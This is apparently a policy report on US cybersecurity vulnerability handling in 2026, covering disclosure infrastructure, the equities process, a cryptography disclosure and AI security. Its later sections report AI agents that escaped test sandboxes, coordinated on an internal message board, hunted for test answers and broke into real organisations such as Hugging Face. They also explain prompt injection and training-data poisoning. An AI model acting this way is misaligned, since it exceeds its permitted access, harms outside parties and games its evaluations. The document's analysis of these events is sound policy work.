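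CISA replies that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts rather than replaces them. Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, hopes the projects can cooperate and expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order." Nobody has published such a flowchart, though it would be easy to produce and would address much of the complaint.

The government can also offer things that the companies lack. Its intelligence agencies know which industries foreign hackers are preparing to attack, and it can warn power and water companies that have no contract with IBM or Chainguard. When a plant can't install a patch because its equipment is too old or specialised, officials can suggest other protections. This kind of work looks much harder to replace than Gold Eagle's scanning and validation, and Cybersecurity Dive found that it had the most support among experts.

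### The CVE catalogue and the disclosure guidance

Once the volunteers fix their library, 300 makers and their customers need a CVE number to refer to the flaw, so Gold Eagle also depends on funding for the CVE catalogue. In April 2025 MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the catalogue under a federal contract, warned that the funding would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment.

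The catalogue outlasted that extension, but its long-term future is less certain. Even if the planned amendment on CISA's role is adopted, Congress would still have to provide the money separately, because defence policy bills authorise programmes without funding them.

CVE records are also less informative than they used to be, because NIST now adds severity scores and lists of affected products to only some published flaws. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who heads the threat-sharing group Cyber Threat Alliance, blames this on smaller federal budgets and staffs, and says that CISA is sending fewer alerts. If NIST doesn't add these details for the image library's flaw, the hospital's scanning tool may not recognise that the scan viewer contains the library, and Gold Eagle's own notice would matter more.

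CISA and its partners published their joint guidance on coordinated disclosure on 15 July, the day after Gold Eagle launched. It helps when a report reaches a software maker, since a maker with a published policy and a working contact address is much easier to deal with. Moussouris objects that the guide leaves out ISO/IEC 30111, the international standard on what a maker should do after receiving a report. Moussouris co-wrote that standard, but the objection is fair, because a company can follow the guide's advice on answering researchers promptly and still have nobody assigned to write the patch.

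### The legal protection for sharing

Of the things Gold Eagle depends on, CISA 2015, the law on sharing threat information, is the most likely to lapse soon. The law protects companies from lawsuits over the information they share, keeps that information confidential, and restricts how regulators can use it. It also lets competitors exchange information without breaking antitrust law. A senior official told reporters at the launch that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law were not renewed.

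The statute counts a security vulnerability as a type of threat information, so it should cover the bank's report about the image library. But it protects the act of sharing, and might not help a bank that reported a flaw in its own systems, failed to fix it and then lost customers' money. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warns that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies have seen little detail about their protections. He would amend the law to add more. Wiley's lawyers suggest that the contract terms for joining Gold Eagle could fill some gaps.

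Congress has meanwhile kept the law alive in short instalments:

| Date | What happened to CISA 2015 |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original ten-year term ended and the law lapsed |
| November 2025 | Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, after which it lapsed again for a few days |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signed a renewal until 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap spending bill moved the expiry to 11 December 2026 |

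The February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). That protected companies that had kept sharing during the lapses, though they couldn't have counted on this protection at the time. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), the pattern of lapses and renewals made long-term planning difficult. The September extension came in a bill to avoid a government shutdown before the midterm elections, as Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported, so the law again depends on negotiations over federal spending.

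The renewal of CISA 2015 has support in both parties, and the administration wants it without conditions. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, is blocking it. Paul has objected to past work on disinformation by the agency also called CISA, and he wants an amendment to stop officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency. Paul's amendment may be worth debating, but it concerns a different activity from the one the law protects.

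Industry groups have warned that companies would share less if the law lapsed. So far the effect looks smaller than they feared. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding it. That would hurt Gold Eagle, which is new and needs companies to begin sharing with it, more than established groups like his, whose members already trust one another.

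Daniel favours a medium-term renewal of the law as it stands, to give legislators time to add newer threats such as distillation attacks on AI models. Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on 1 November for a ten-year renewal (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). At that point, the House version of the annual defence bill included one, but the Senate version did not. Congress often finishes the defence bill at the very end of the year or early the next, so even if lawmakers reach a deal, companies could be without protection for some weeks after 11 December unless Congress passes another stopgap.

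## Flaws the government learns of and may keep secret

Through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, an interagency procedure, officials weigh whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for the government's own operations. A bank that reports a flaw to Gold Eagle wants it fixed, but the NSA may have a reason to delay disclosure because a foreign ministry might use the same software. The March 2026 Cyber Strategy supports offensive operations, which gives agencies more reason to keep such flaws secret.

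### How agencies decide

*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) contains the public rules, under which agencies should disclose a flaw unless they can demonstrate an overriding interest in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The White House released this charter six months after the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals with an exploit stolen from the NSA. The NSA had reportedly used the underlying Windows flaw for more than five years before warning Microsoft.

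A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. Officials treat a flaw as publicly known once the software's maker knows about it, even if nobody else does. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The agency that learned of the flaw sends a description, a list of affected products and a recommendation to the secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to agree or object.
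3. If an agency objects, those involved have seven business days to settle the matter.
4. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if it can't reach consensus. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, officials should tell the maker within seven business days where possible. The board reviews the flaws it keeps once a year.

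The board meets monthly. Its members come from the White House budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department.

Members have to consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether customers would install a patch. They weigh these factors against the intelligence the flaw could provide and whether agencies could get it another way. They also consider how companies and allies would react if they learned that the government had known. The charter doesn't assign weights to these criteria, so two boards could reasonably reach opposite decisions about the same flaw.

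The government has options between disclosing a flaw and staying silent. It can publish advice on protecting systems without describing the flaw, secretly warn allied governments, or restrict its own use of the flaw.

The biggest gap is the exemption, detailed in a classified annex, for flaws covered by agreements with partners or connected to sensitive operations. An agency only has to catalogue these flaws and report them to the board's chair. In 2016, before the charter, the FBI showed how such an agreement can work when it paid an outside party to unlock a terrorist's iPhone. The FBI said it had nothing to submit for review because it had not bought the technical details.

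### The published figures

The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. Makers had already fixed some of the rest, and the agency kept the others. The NSA didn't say how many flaws there were, how severe they were, or how long it had used them before disclosing them. An agency could report the same percentage if it disclosed 91 minor flaws and kept the nine most dangerous.

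Since 2019, Congress has required the Director of National Intelligence to issue an annual report that includes a public count of the flaws disclosed. The first public count was 39, for fiscal year 2023. Agencies had considered ten of those in earlier years, so they had probably kept them secret for a time. The law does not require a public count of the flaws submitted or exempted, so the public cannot tell what share the government disclosed.

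The process is probably still in use, since there was no public sign as of 7 December 2026 that the administration had replaced the charter. In September, Daniel (2026), who had overseen the process in Obama's White House, argued in *After the Flood* for changes to the existing process. But the charter says the board is chaired by the White House cybersecurity coordinator or a successor, and Trump's first administration abolished the coordinator's job in 2018. It isn't publicly clear who chairs the board now, or whether it still meets every month. Intelligence agencies must tell Congress's intelligence committees about significant changes within 30 days, so the committees may know more than the public.

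### Too many flaws for a monthly meeting

Daniel's main concern is the number of flaws that AI will find. If government teams with frontier models found 1,600 qualifying flaws in a year, about the number of valid bugs Anthropic had reported by July, the board would have 133 to review at each monthly meeting. At ten minutes each, that would take 22 hours. Agencies could settle most cases without a meeting, but staff at ten agencies would still have only five business days to assess each one. They would probably start approving whatever the submitting agency recommended.

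The government may also be more tempted to keep AI-discovered flaws secret. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google* that Google found these flaws more likely to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, an ability intelligence agencies usually want.

### The risk that somebody else finds the flaw

Keeping a flaw secret makes the most sense when nobody else is likely to find it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws in one private stockpile within a year. Other researchers at the time put the rate for some widely used software at 15% or more. Both estimates predate AI models that can search thousands of programs at once.

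If *r* is the chance that somebody outside the government finds a given flaw in any month, the chance that somebody finds it within *t* months is 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ.

| Monthly chance of rediscovery | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 3% | 6% |
| 5% | 5% | 26% | 46% |
| 10% | 10% | 47% | 72% |

The top row is close to the RAND estimate, and the other two rows are guesses about a world with many capable models. In the middle row, if the board kept 100 flaws secret, outsiders would know about 46 of them by the time of its annual review.

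The rate would change over time. A flaw that only the best American model can find might be fairly safe until rivals catch up, which would take four to seven months by the British estimate. If the monthly chance of somebody else finding the flaw were 0.5% for five months and then jumped to 10%, the cumulative chance would be about 2% when the rival models arrived and 53% at the annual review. A yearly review therefore looks much too slow. The board could instead set an expiry date for each secret, based on when similar models are likely to be available.

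Keeping a flaw secret is worth less once someone else finds it. A defender will get it patched, which ends the government's access, and a criminal or foreign spy may use it against Americans. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes the government's side of this loss. On balance, rediscovery seems to favour disclosing more flaws and doing it sooner, except where a flaw is unusually hard to find or almost no American uses the product. An intelligence officer might instead conclude that the remaining exploits are more valuable and should stay secret. Another respectable argument for secrecy is that disclosing one flaw helps little if AI can quickly find attackers another, but if flaws are that easy to find, the NSA could also replace an exploit it gave up.

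### The NSA's conflicting jobs

The NSA would be difficult to place in this process even without AI, because it is both an attacker and a defender. Its newer jobs under Executive Order 14409, setting the threshold for covered frontier models and advising on the clearinghouse, also give it more information about flaws. For example, if officials ran a new model on real software during the 30-day access period, they could find flaws before anyone else had the model. The charter would then appear to apply, but the order's public text does not make clear who must submit the flaws for review.

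There are good reasons to involve the NSA. Its hackers attack systems for a living, so they understand which flaws are dangerous. The agency also sometimes discloses flaws that its hackers could have used. In January 2020 it publicly took credit for reporting a serious one in the way Windows checks digital certificates.

The conflict is mostly over information, because other agencies can outvote the NSA when it wants to keep a flaw secret, but only if they know about the flaw. The NSA runs the secretariat, and it probably has more people who can judge technical claims about a flaw's value than the rest of the board combined. Under the charter, agencies also report flaws in NSA-approved cryptography to the NSA, which must then submit them to the process.

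### Flaws that people report for repair

No public rule clearly prevents the government from using a flaw that someone reported so it could be fixed. An earlier version of the policy, *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), expressly covered flaws that companies or foreign allies had disclosed to the government. Officials therefore expected to decide what to do with these flaws rather than disclose them automatically.

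The 2017 charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process is ambiguous about flaws that outsiders report to the government. It applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw, which would include a report from a bank, but its stated preference for disclosure refers to flaws the government itself discovered. It also exempts flaws from researchers and incident responders that officials intend to disclose quickly. This exemption avoids a vote that could delay disclosure, but it doesn't forbid anyone from using a flaw in the meantime.

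CISA 2015, the law on sharing threat information, comes closest to banning agencies from using flaws shared with them for hacking. It lets federal agencies use information shared under it "solely" for listed purposes, mainly protecting systems, identifying threats and flaws, and dealing with certain serious crimes. Spying on foreign officials is not a listed purpose, but the government might argue that breaking into a hacking group's servers protects American systems. Outsiders would be unlikely to discover a violation because the operation would be secret.

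If the law expires on 11 December 2026, as currently scheduled, the restriction would still cover reports made before then, but later ones might not be protected. A researcher who wants certainty should probably tell the maker before the government, because the flaw then falls outside the equities process and the maker can start on a patch.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

A researcher who finds a weakness in a widely used encryption method has no single maker to tell, because thousands of products may depend on that method. The makers of those products have to switch to a different method, because no patch can repair the weakness.

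Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet. The companies said they had told the US government "promptly" and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect the federal post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027.

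Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which reports results on a proposed signature scheme and a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, but the December findings do, so publishing the methods could help an attacker while most organisations still depend on the old mathematics.

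On 2 December, the NSA publicly advised owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, in a release quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). The agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Delay is therefore risky even if nobody can break the encryption today. In its guidance, the NSA also told operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of them widely used to secure websites, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026).

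In a calmer joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office wrote that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", which leaves room for a narrow threat to particular targets. The two messages are compatible, since classified networks may need to hold secrets for decades and replacing their equipment takes years. Many people understandably found them confusing, however. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the administration and the companies coordinated their statements.

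Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a firmer assessment on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in use, and posed no immediate threat. He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and the centre kept its timetable, under which the most important systems are due to move by the end of 2030. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) adds that the centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's own eavesdropping agency, so its second opinion is useful but not fully independent.

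Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, which the companies say "have always existed". No public evidence shows whether it did. Whitehouse's word "new" doesn't settle the question, because he may have meant new to the centre or new to science. Soghoian also criticises NIST, which sets the civilian standards, for not naming any affected algorithm. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that the government had briefed, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves, the two main families of web encryption, are affected.

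It is also not public whether the Equities Review Board considered the findings. Officials published protective advice but kept the flaw secret, which resembles one of the charter's middle options.

Keeping the methods secret seems right for now, but the case for hiding the names of the algorithms is weaker. Although naming them would show rivals where to look, the NSA's list and Cloudflare's advice have already narrowed the search. A hospital with a small budget also needs to know which systems to replace first.

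The NSA has also tried to limit further discoveries. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at its request, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report that Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic's pause began in October, so the NSA probably knew of some findings a month or more before the public warning. The agency is now considering security clearances for such work and a "first look" at significant results. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman of OpenAI accepts that the government should decide how companies do this research and who sees the results. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort will fail because foreign companies can do the same research.

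Soghoian has the better argument on timing. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones, and the British range is four to seven months. Counting from October, models of similar skill could therefore arrive between January and May 2027. That is before Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems, and more than three years before Britain's deadline. Rivals may need longer, because a model with similar test scores won't necessarily find the same mathematics. But a pause stops American researchers from checking which other methods are weak, and a first-look rule would give the NSA every important result before the people who need to replace the affected systems see it.

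## Security flaws in AI systems and agents that leave their test environments

AI systems have security flaws too. Some are ordinary bugs that engineers can patch, such as a mistake in a customer login page. Flaws in how a model behaves are more difficult, and federal policy has dealt with them much less than with the flaws AI finds in other people's code. They became harder to ignore in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own agents (models that can take actions, such as running commands) had broken into outside organisations during tests.

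### How attackers can misuse a model

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to sort its email and book appointments. A stranger could attack it through prompt injection, by sending a message with hidden instructions to forward patients' records. The model receives the hospital's instructions and the stranger's as one stream of text and can't reliably distinguish them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advised organisations to limit the damage a successful attack could do. For example, the hospital could let its agent read email but not send records.

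In a jailbreak, like the one Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5, the attacker is the user.

An attacker can also plant material in a model's training data before the model exists. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that about 250 planted documents gave models of very different sizes a hidden trigger. The trigger only made the models write gibberish, and a more harmful one might be harder to plant. But developers train models on far more text than anyone can read, so they could easily miss 250 documents.

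A thief who copies a closed model's weights can strip out its safeguards, as anyone can with an open model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) listed 38 ways to steal weights and concluded that developers would probably need government help to resist the most capable foreign states.

### Why CVE numbers and patches fit these flaws badly

Engineers can usually reproduce the result of a malformed request to the file-transfer program, but a model may ignore the instructions in the same planted email 99 times and follow them the next time. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, described tests of whether injected text could take over an agent. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

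This makes it hard to say when a flaw is fixed. Suppose the stranger's email works once in 100 tries. If the tries are independent, someone who sends 200 emails has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A defence that stops 99% of the successful emails cuts that chance to about 2%, but an attacker can raise it to 63% by sending 10,000 emails, which costs almost nothing. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases. That is a good result by the standards of the field, but nobody would accept a conventional patch that worked 99% of the time.

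These flaws are also hard to count. If one jailbreak works on models from five developers, each developer has to retrain its own model, so the CVE rule about independent fixes suggests that this single technique should get five numbers. If a thousand companies have built products on one of those models, the rule on flawed libraries suggests that their products don't need further numbers. A company might therefore never learn from the catalogue that its appointment-booking agent has the flaw.

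Retraining changes a model's behaviour in general, while a software patch changes only the faulty code. Retraining can make the model worse at other work, and testers can't check every possible input afterwards. Adding a separate classifier, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, avoids retraining but can still interrupt ordinary work. The developer of an open-weight model can't replace copies people have already downloaded.

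The CVE system still works for some AI flaws. In 2025 Microsoft assigned a CVE number to a prompt injection flaw in its Copilot assistant that could have leaked a company's internal data, and fixed it on its own servers. The flaw was in one vendor's product, and Microsoft could block the leak without making the model immune to every deceptive email. The system seems useful for flaws in the software built around a model, and much less useful for the model's own tendencies.

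### What officials ordered and what agencies delivered

Trump's June 2025 cyber order, Executive Order 14306, gave the Defense and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence until 1 November 2025 to "incorporate management of AI software vulnerabilities and compromises" into their agencies' existing procedures (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents). That date fell during a long government shutdown. The agencies could comply by amending internal documents, so it is unclear from outside whether they did.

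Even full compliance would leave a gap, because CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list only if the flaw has a CVE number and a clear remedy. A jailbreak that criminals use every day might have neither, in which case it would never trigger the list's patching deadlines for federal agencies.

In its July 2025 Action Plan, the White House also proposed an information-sharing centre for AI security, the AI-ISAC. Banks, hospitals and water companies already use such centres to warn one another of attacks. Homeland Security was to set it up with CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 the centre was still in development. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the government wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*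 (2026). The concern was reasonable, but it apparently worried officials less five months later, when they opened Gold Eagle alongside several industry projects. Gold Eagle handles ordinary software flaws, so it does not replace the proposed AI centre.

NIST has produced more that outsiders can inspect. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It has also been adapting the federal catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents that work together. These adaptations could have more effect than the profile, because federal agencies already have to use the catalogue. However, a hospital could not use either the profile or the adaptations to find out which model best resists prompt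 injection.

The government has meanwhile given up one way of holding its software suppliers to security practices. In January 2026, after Trump had dropped Biden's stricter rules on attestation, the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement for suppliers' security attestations and let each agency decide what to ask for. The standard form had never covered AI-specific practices, although NIST had published some for model developers in July 2024, including ones for protecting training data and weights. Adding these to the form would have been fairly easy, but now each agency has to write its own terms for AI suppliers, and a small agency may not know what to ask for.

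In place of the stricter rules, Trump ordered NIST to set up an industry consortium by 1 August 2025 to show how companies can apply NIST's secure-development guidance (Federal Register, 2025). NIST announced the consortium just before the deadline. The consortium will probably help companies that want to write secure software more than a form would, but it does nothing to make other companies improve.

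### The June 2026 memorandum on protecting models

Trump gave the theft of models more attention in NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that he signed on 5 June 2026, three days after Executive Order 14409. In the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), he gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure their most advanced AI. The partnerships may include:

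- sharing intelligence about threats;
- joint red-team exercises and security research;
- help with vetting staff;
- better physical and cyber security for data centres.

Nevo and colleagues thought developers would need this kind of help. A company can't find out by itself whether a job applicant works for a foreign intelligence service. The memorandum also covers distillation.

Officials had the same 120 days to write baseline security practices for AI in national security work and standard methods for testing it. They must send both to White House advisers for review before publication, and may withhold the testing methods. Officials could therefore have met the deadline even if neither document is public, but companies outside the partnerships can't follow practices they haven't seen.

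Agencies must ensure that no company can materially change an AI system the military relies on without the government's knowledge and approval, which may make AI flaws harder to fix. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the accompanying fact sheet, presents this requirement as protection for troops, and it fits the Pentagon's complaints about Anthropic. But developers respond to a new jailbreak or injection technique by changing the model or its filters. If approval takes three weeks, the military could be using the vulnerable version that much longer than ordinary customers. The government could avoid this delay by approving urgent security changes in advance.

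The memorandum defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. This standard definition covers theft, poisoning and sabotage, but it does not obviously cover a model that works as designed and attacks someone else's computers.

### What the agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past the controls meant to keep them offline and searched for answers to the test. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Mission Local reported that the agents had set up an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems, that about 1,200 agents found it, and that about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face recorded more than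 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED.

The agents gained nothing by it. Most already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, but they had read that the test also checked how they reached it, which OpenAI's version didn't. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI concluded that agents with no good way to give up on an impossible task had turned to increasingly risky strategies.

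OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems. According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but this was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing contractor. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company.

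Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. This is partly convincing, because a person told that every target is fictional would also behave differently. But in all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, and it never stopped for that reason. Only the newest of the three models stopped when it recognised a real target. Anthropic rightly cautions that three unplanned incidents can't establish a trend. Mythos 5 also accounted for most of the unauthorised actions in the UK institute's July tests.

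*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed two more cases, including a break-in at a real website, on the day the institute published its findings. Meta disclosed a similar incident, and Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

### How late the disclosures came

| | Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Three organisations (Anthropic) | Australian Medicare statistics site (OpenAI) |
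|---|---|---|---|
| Access began | 10 July | April, in the earliest case | 18 June |
| Developer recognised it | 20 July | 23–24 July | Mid-August |
| Developer told those affected | By 21 July | 27 July, though it could not reach one of them | 10 September |
| Public learned of it | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 30 July, from Anthropic | Late September, from Australia's government |

Most of these delays occurred because developers didn't notice what their agents had done. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff missed the first signs for weeks. OpenAI's later account is worse in one way, because an internal team saw agents using the message board and getting forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who responded to a related security problem in early July didn't grasp what this meant.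 They made some repairs, and the tests resumed days before the attack on Hugging Face.

In the Australian case, OpenAI found the activity in mid-August but waited almost a month to tell anyone, and then sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Anthropic took about three days to disclose its own incidents after identifying them, so a month's delay was avoidable.

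Accounts differ on whether the Australian incident was a hack. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had found a way around blocks to reach non-public files. But *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) describes archived code from the site that directed visitors to an address with no login. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs when Martin wrote. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). Whether or not it was a hack, Services Australia needed to hear about the incident promptly, if only to repair its site.

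No general federal law clearly required the developers to report any of this. California has a law that requires reporting of serious AI incidents, but a state official said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had predicted this difficulty in July, partly because most of the law's categories require physical injury or enormous damage.

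American data-breach laws mostly require the organisation that lost the data to give notice, which works only if that organisation knows about the breach. Hugging Face detected the attack on it, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing and might never have known without Anthropic's review. The developer has the agent's full record, so it is usually much better placed than the affected organisation to discover what happened.

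Europe may act first. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the incidents in October as the first test of the European Union's AI rules. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

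The voluntary testing scheme in Executive Order 14409 would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for it, so the period of government access before release would never have begun. Government testers could also cause such an incident, since the order's protections for models in government hands include cybersecurity measures but don't explicitly require testers to keep a model from reaching outside systems.

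### Outsiders who look for flaws in AI

Developers found most of these incidents in their own records, which outsiders can't see. But outsiders can test released models, and they often try things that a company's staff didn't think of. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argued that the means of reporting AI flaws lag far behind those for ordinary software. They made three proposals:

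- Researchers should use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that companies can reproduce and rank what they receive.
- Developers should accept reports on a broad range of flaws, and promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules or close their accounts.
- A shared system should pass each report to everyone it affects.

The last proposal matters most for flaws that affect many models. A researcher whose jailbreak works on models from eight companies now has to find eight contact addresses, and some of the companies may accept reports only of conventional security bugs. If one company announces the jailbreak first, an attacker could use it on the other seven companies' models.

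One objection, suggested by Moussouris's figures on unpatched software flaws, is that easier reporting would overwhelm companies with weak reports, many written by AI. A standard form would help companies sort the reports, but it would not help when a flaw has no fix. When a flaw may never have a complete fix, the company can keep asking the researcher to delay publication, so a fixed deadline seems more important for AI flaws than for flaws in other software.

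The legal promise is the simplest of these measures, and CISA and the NSA already recommend a similar one to software makers. Without it, a researcher who tries to make a chatbot misbehave may break the company's terms of use. That alone is unlikely to be a federal crime, but the company can close the researcher's account, and the threat of a lawsuit may deter a student. The Fable 5 affair may have made companies warier, because it showed that one report of a jailbreak could lead the government to restrict a product worldwide.

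### The order's emphasis on prosecution

In Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the laws on hacking, wire fraud and identity fraud against "anyone" who uses AI to break into or damage a computer illegally. The law firm Linklaters points out that the section creates no new offences. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes its target as malicious actors, which is surely what the drafters intended, but the section has no exception for researchers.

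An older policy gives researchers some protection. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline hacking charges for good-faith security research, meaning work to find or fix a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. Section 4 doesn't mention or revoke this policy. The section covers only illegal access, so someone who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account has little reason to fear it.

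The risk is greater for a researcher who tests agents. Suppose a graduate student has permission to probe one clinic's booking agent and uses her own agent to do it. If her agent follows a link into another clinic's records, she has used AI to reach a computer without permission. She would have a good defence, because the main hacking offences require intent, but she might need a lawyer to make it. The 2022 policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop the second clinic from suing. It covers research on security flaws, so it might not help someone testing whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice.

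The intent requirement would also make it hard to prosecute OpenAI or Anthropic for their agents' break-ins, since neither company meant to attack anyone. That outcome is probably right, because criminal law is poorly suited to accidents during safety tests, and fear of prosecution would discourage companies from searching their records as Anthropic did. But it may leave a researcher who deliberately probes one system without permission at greater criminal risk than a company whose agents accidentally break into several. The administration could reduce researchers' risk by stating publicly that the 2022 policy still applies when they use AI.

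## Company audits and incident reports under the federal accord and state law

In response to the summer's break-ins, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the nonbinding September accord on 29 September 2026. In it, the companies promise to control their models and let outsiders check the controls. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The administration has spent more than a year trying to displace state AI laws, so the accord could end up as the only system left.

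### The four promises

The accord, officially titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is about a page long. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. More than a dozen executives came to the White House that day (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*), so fewer than half of them signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

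Each company promises four "layers" of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
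2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that problems get fixed.

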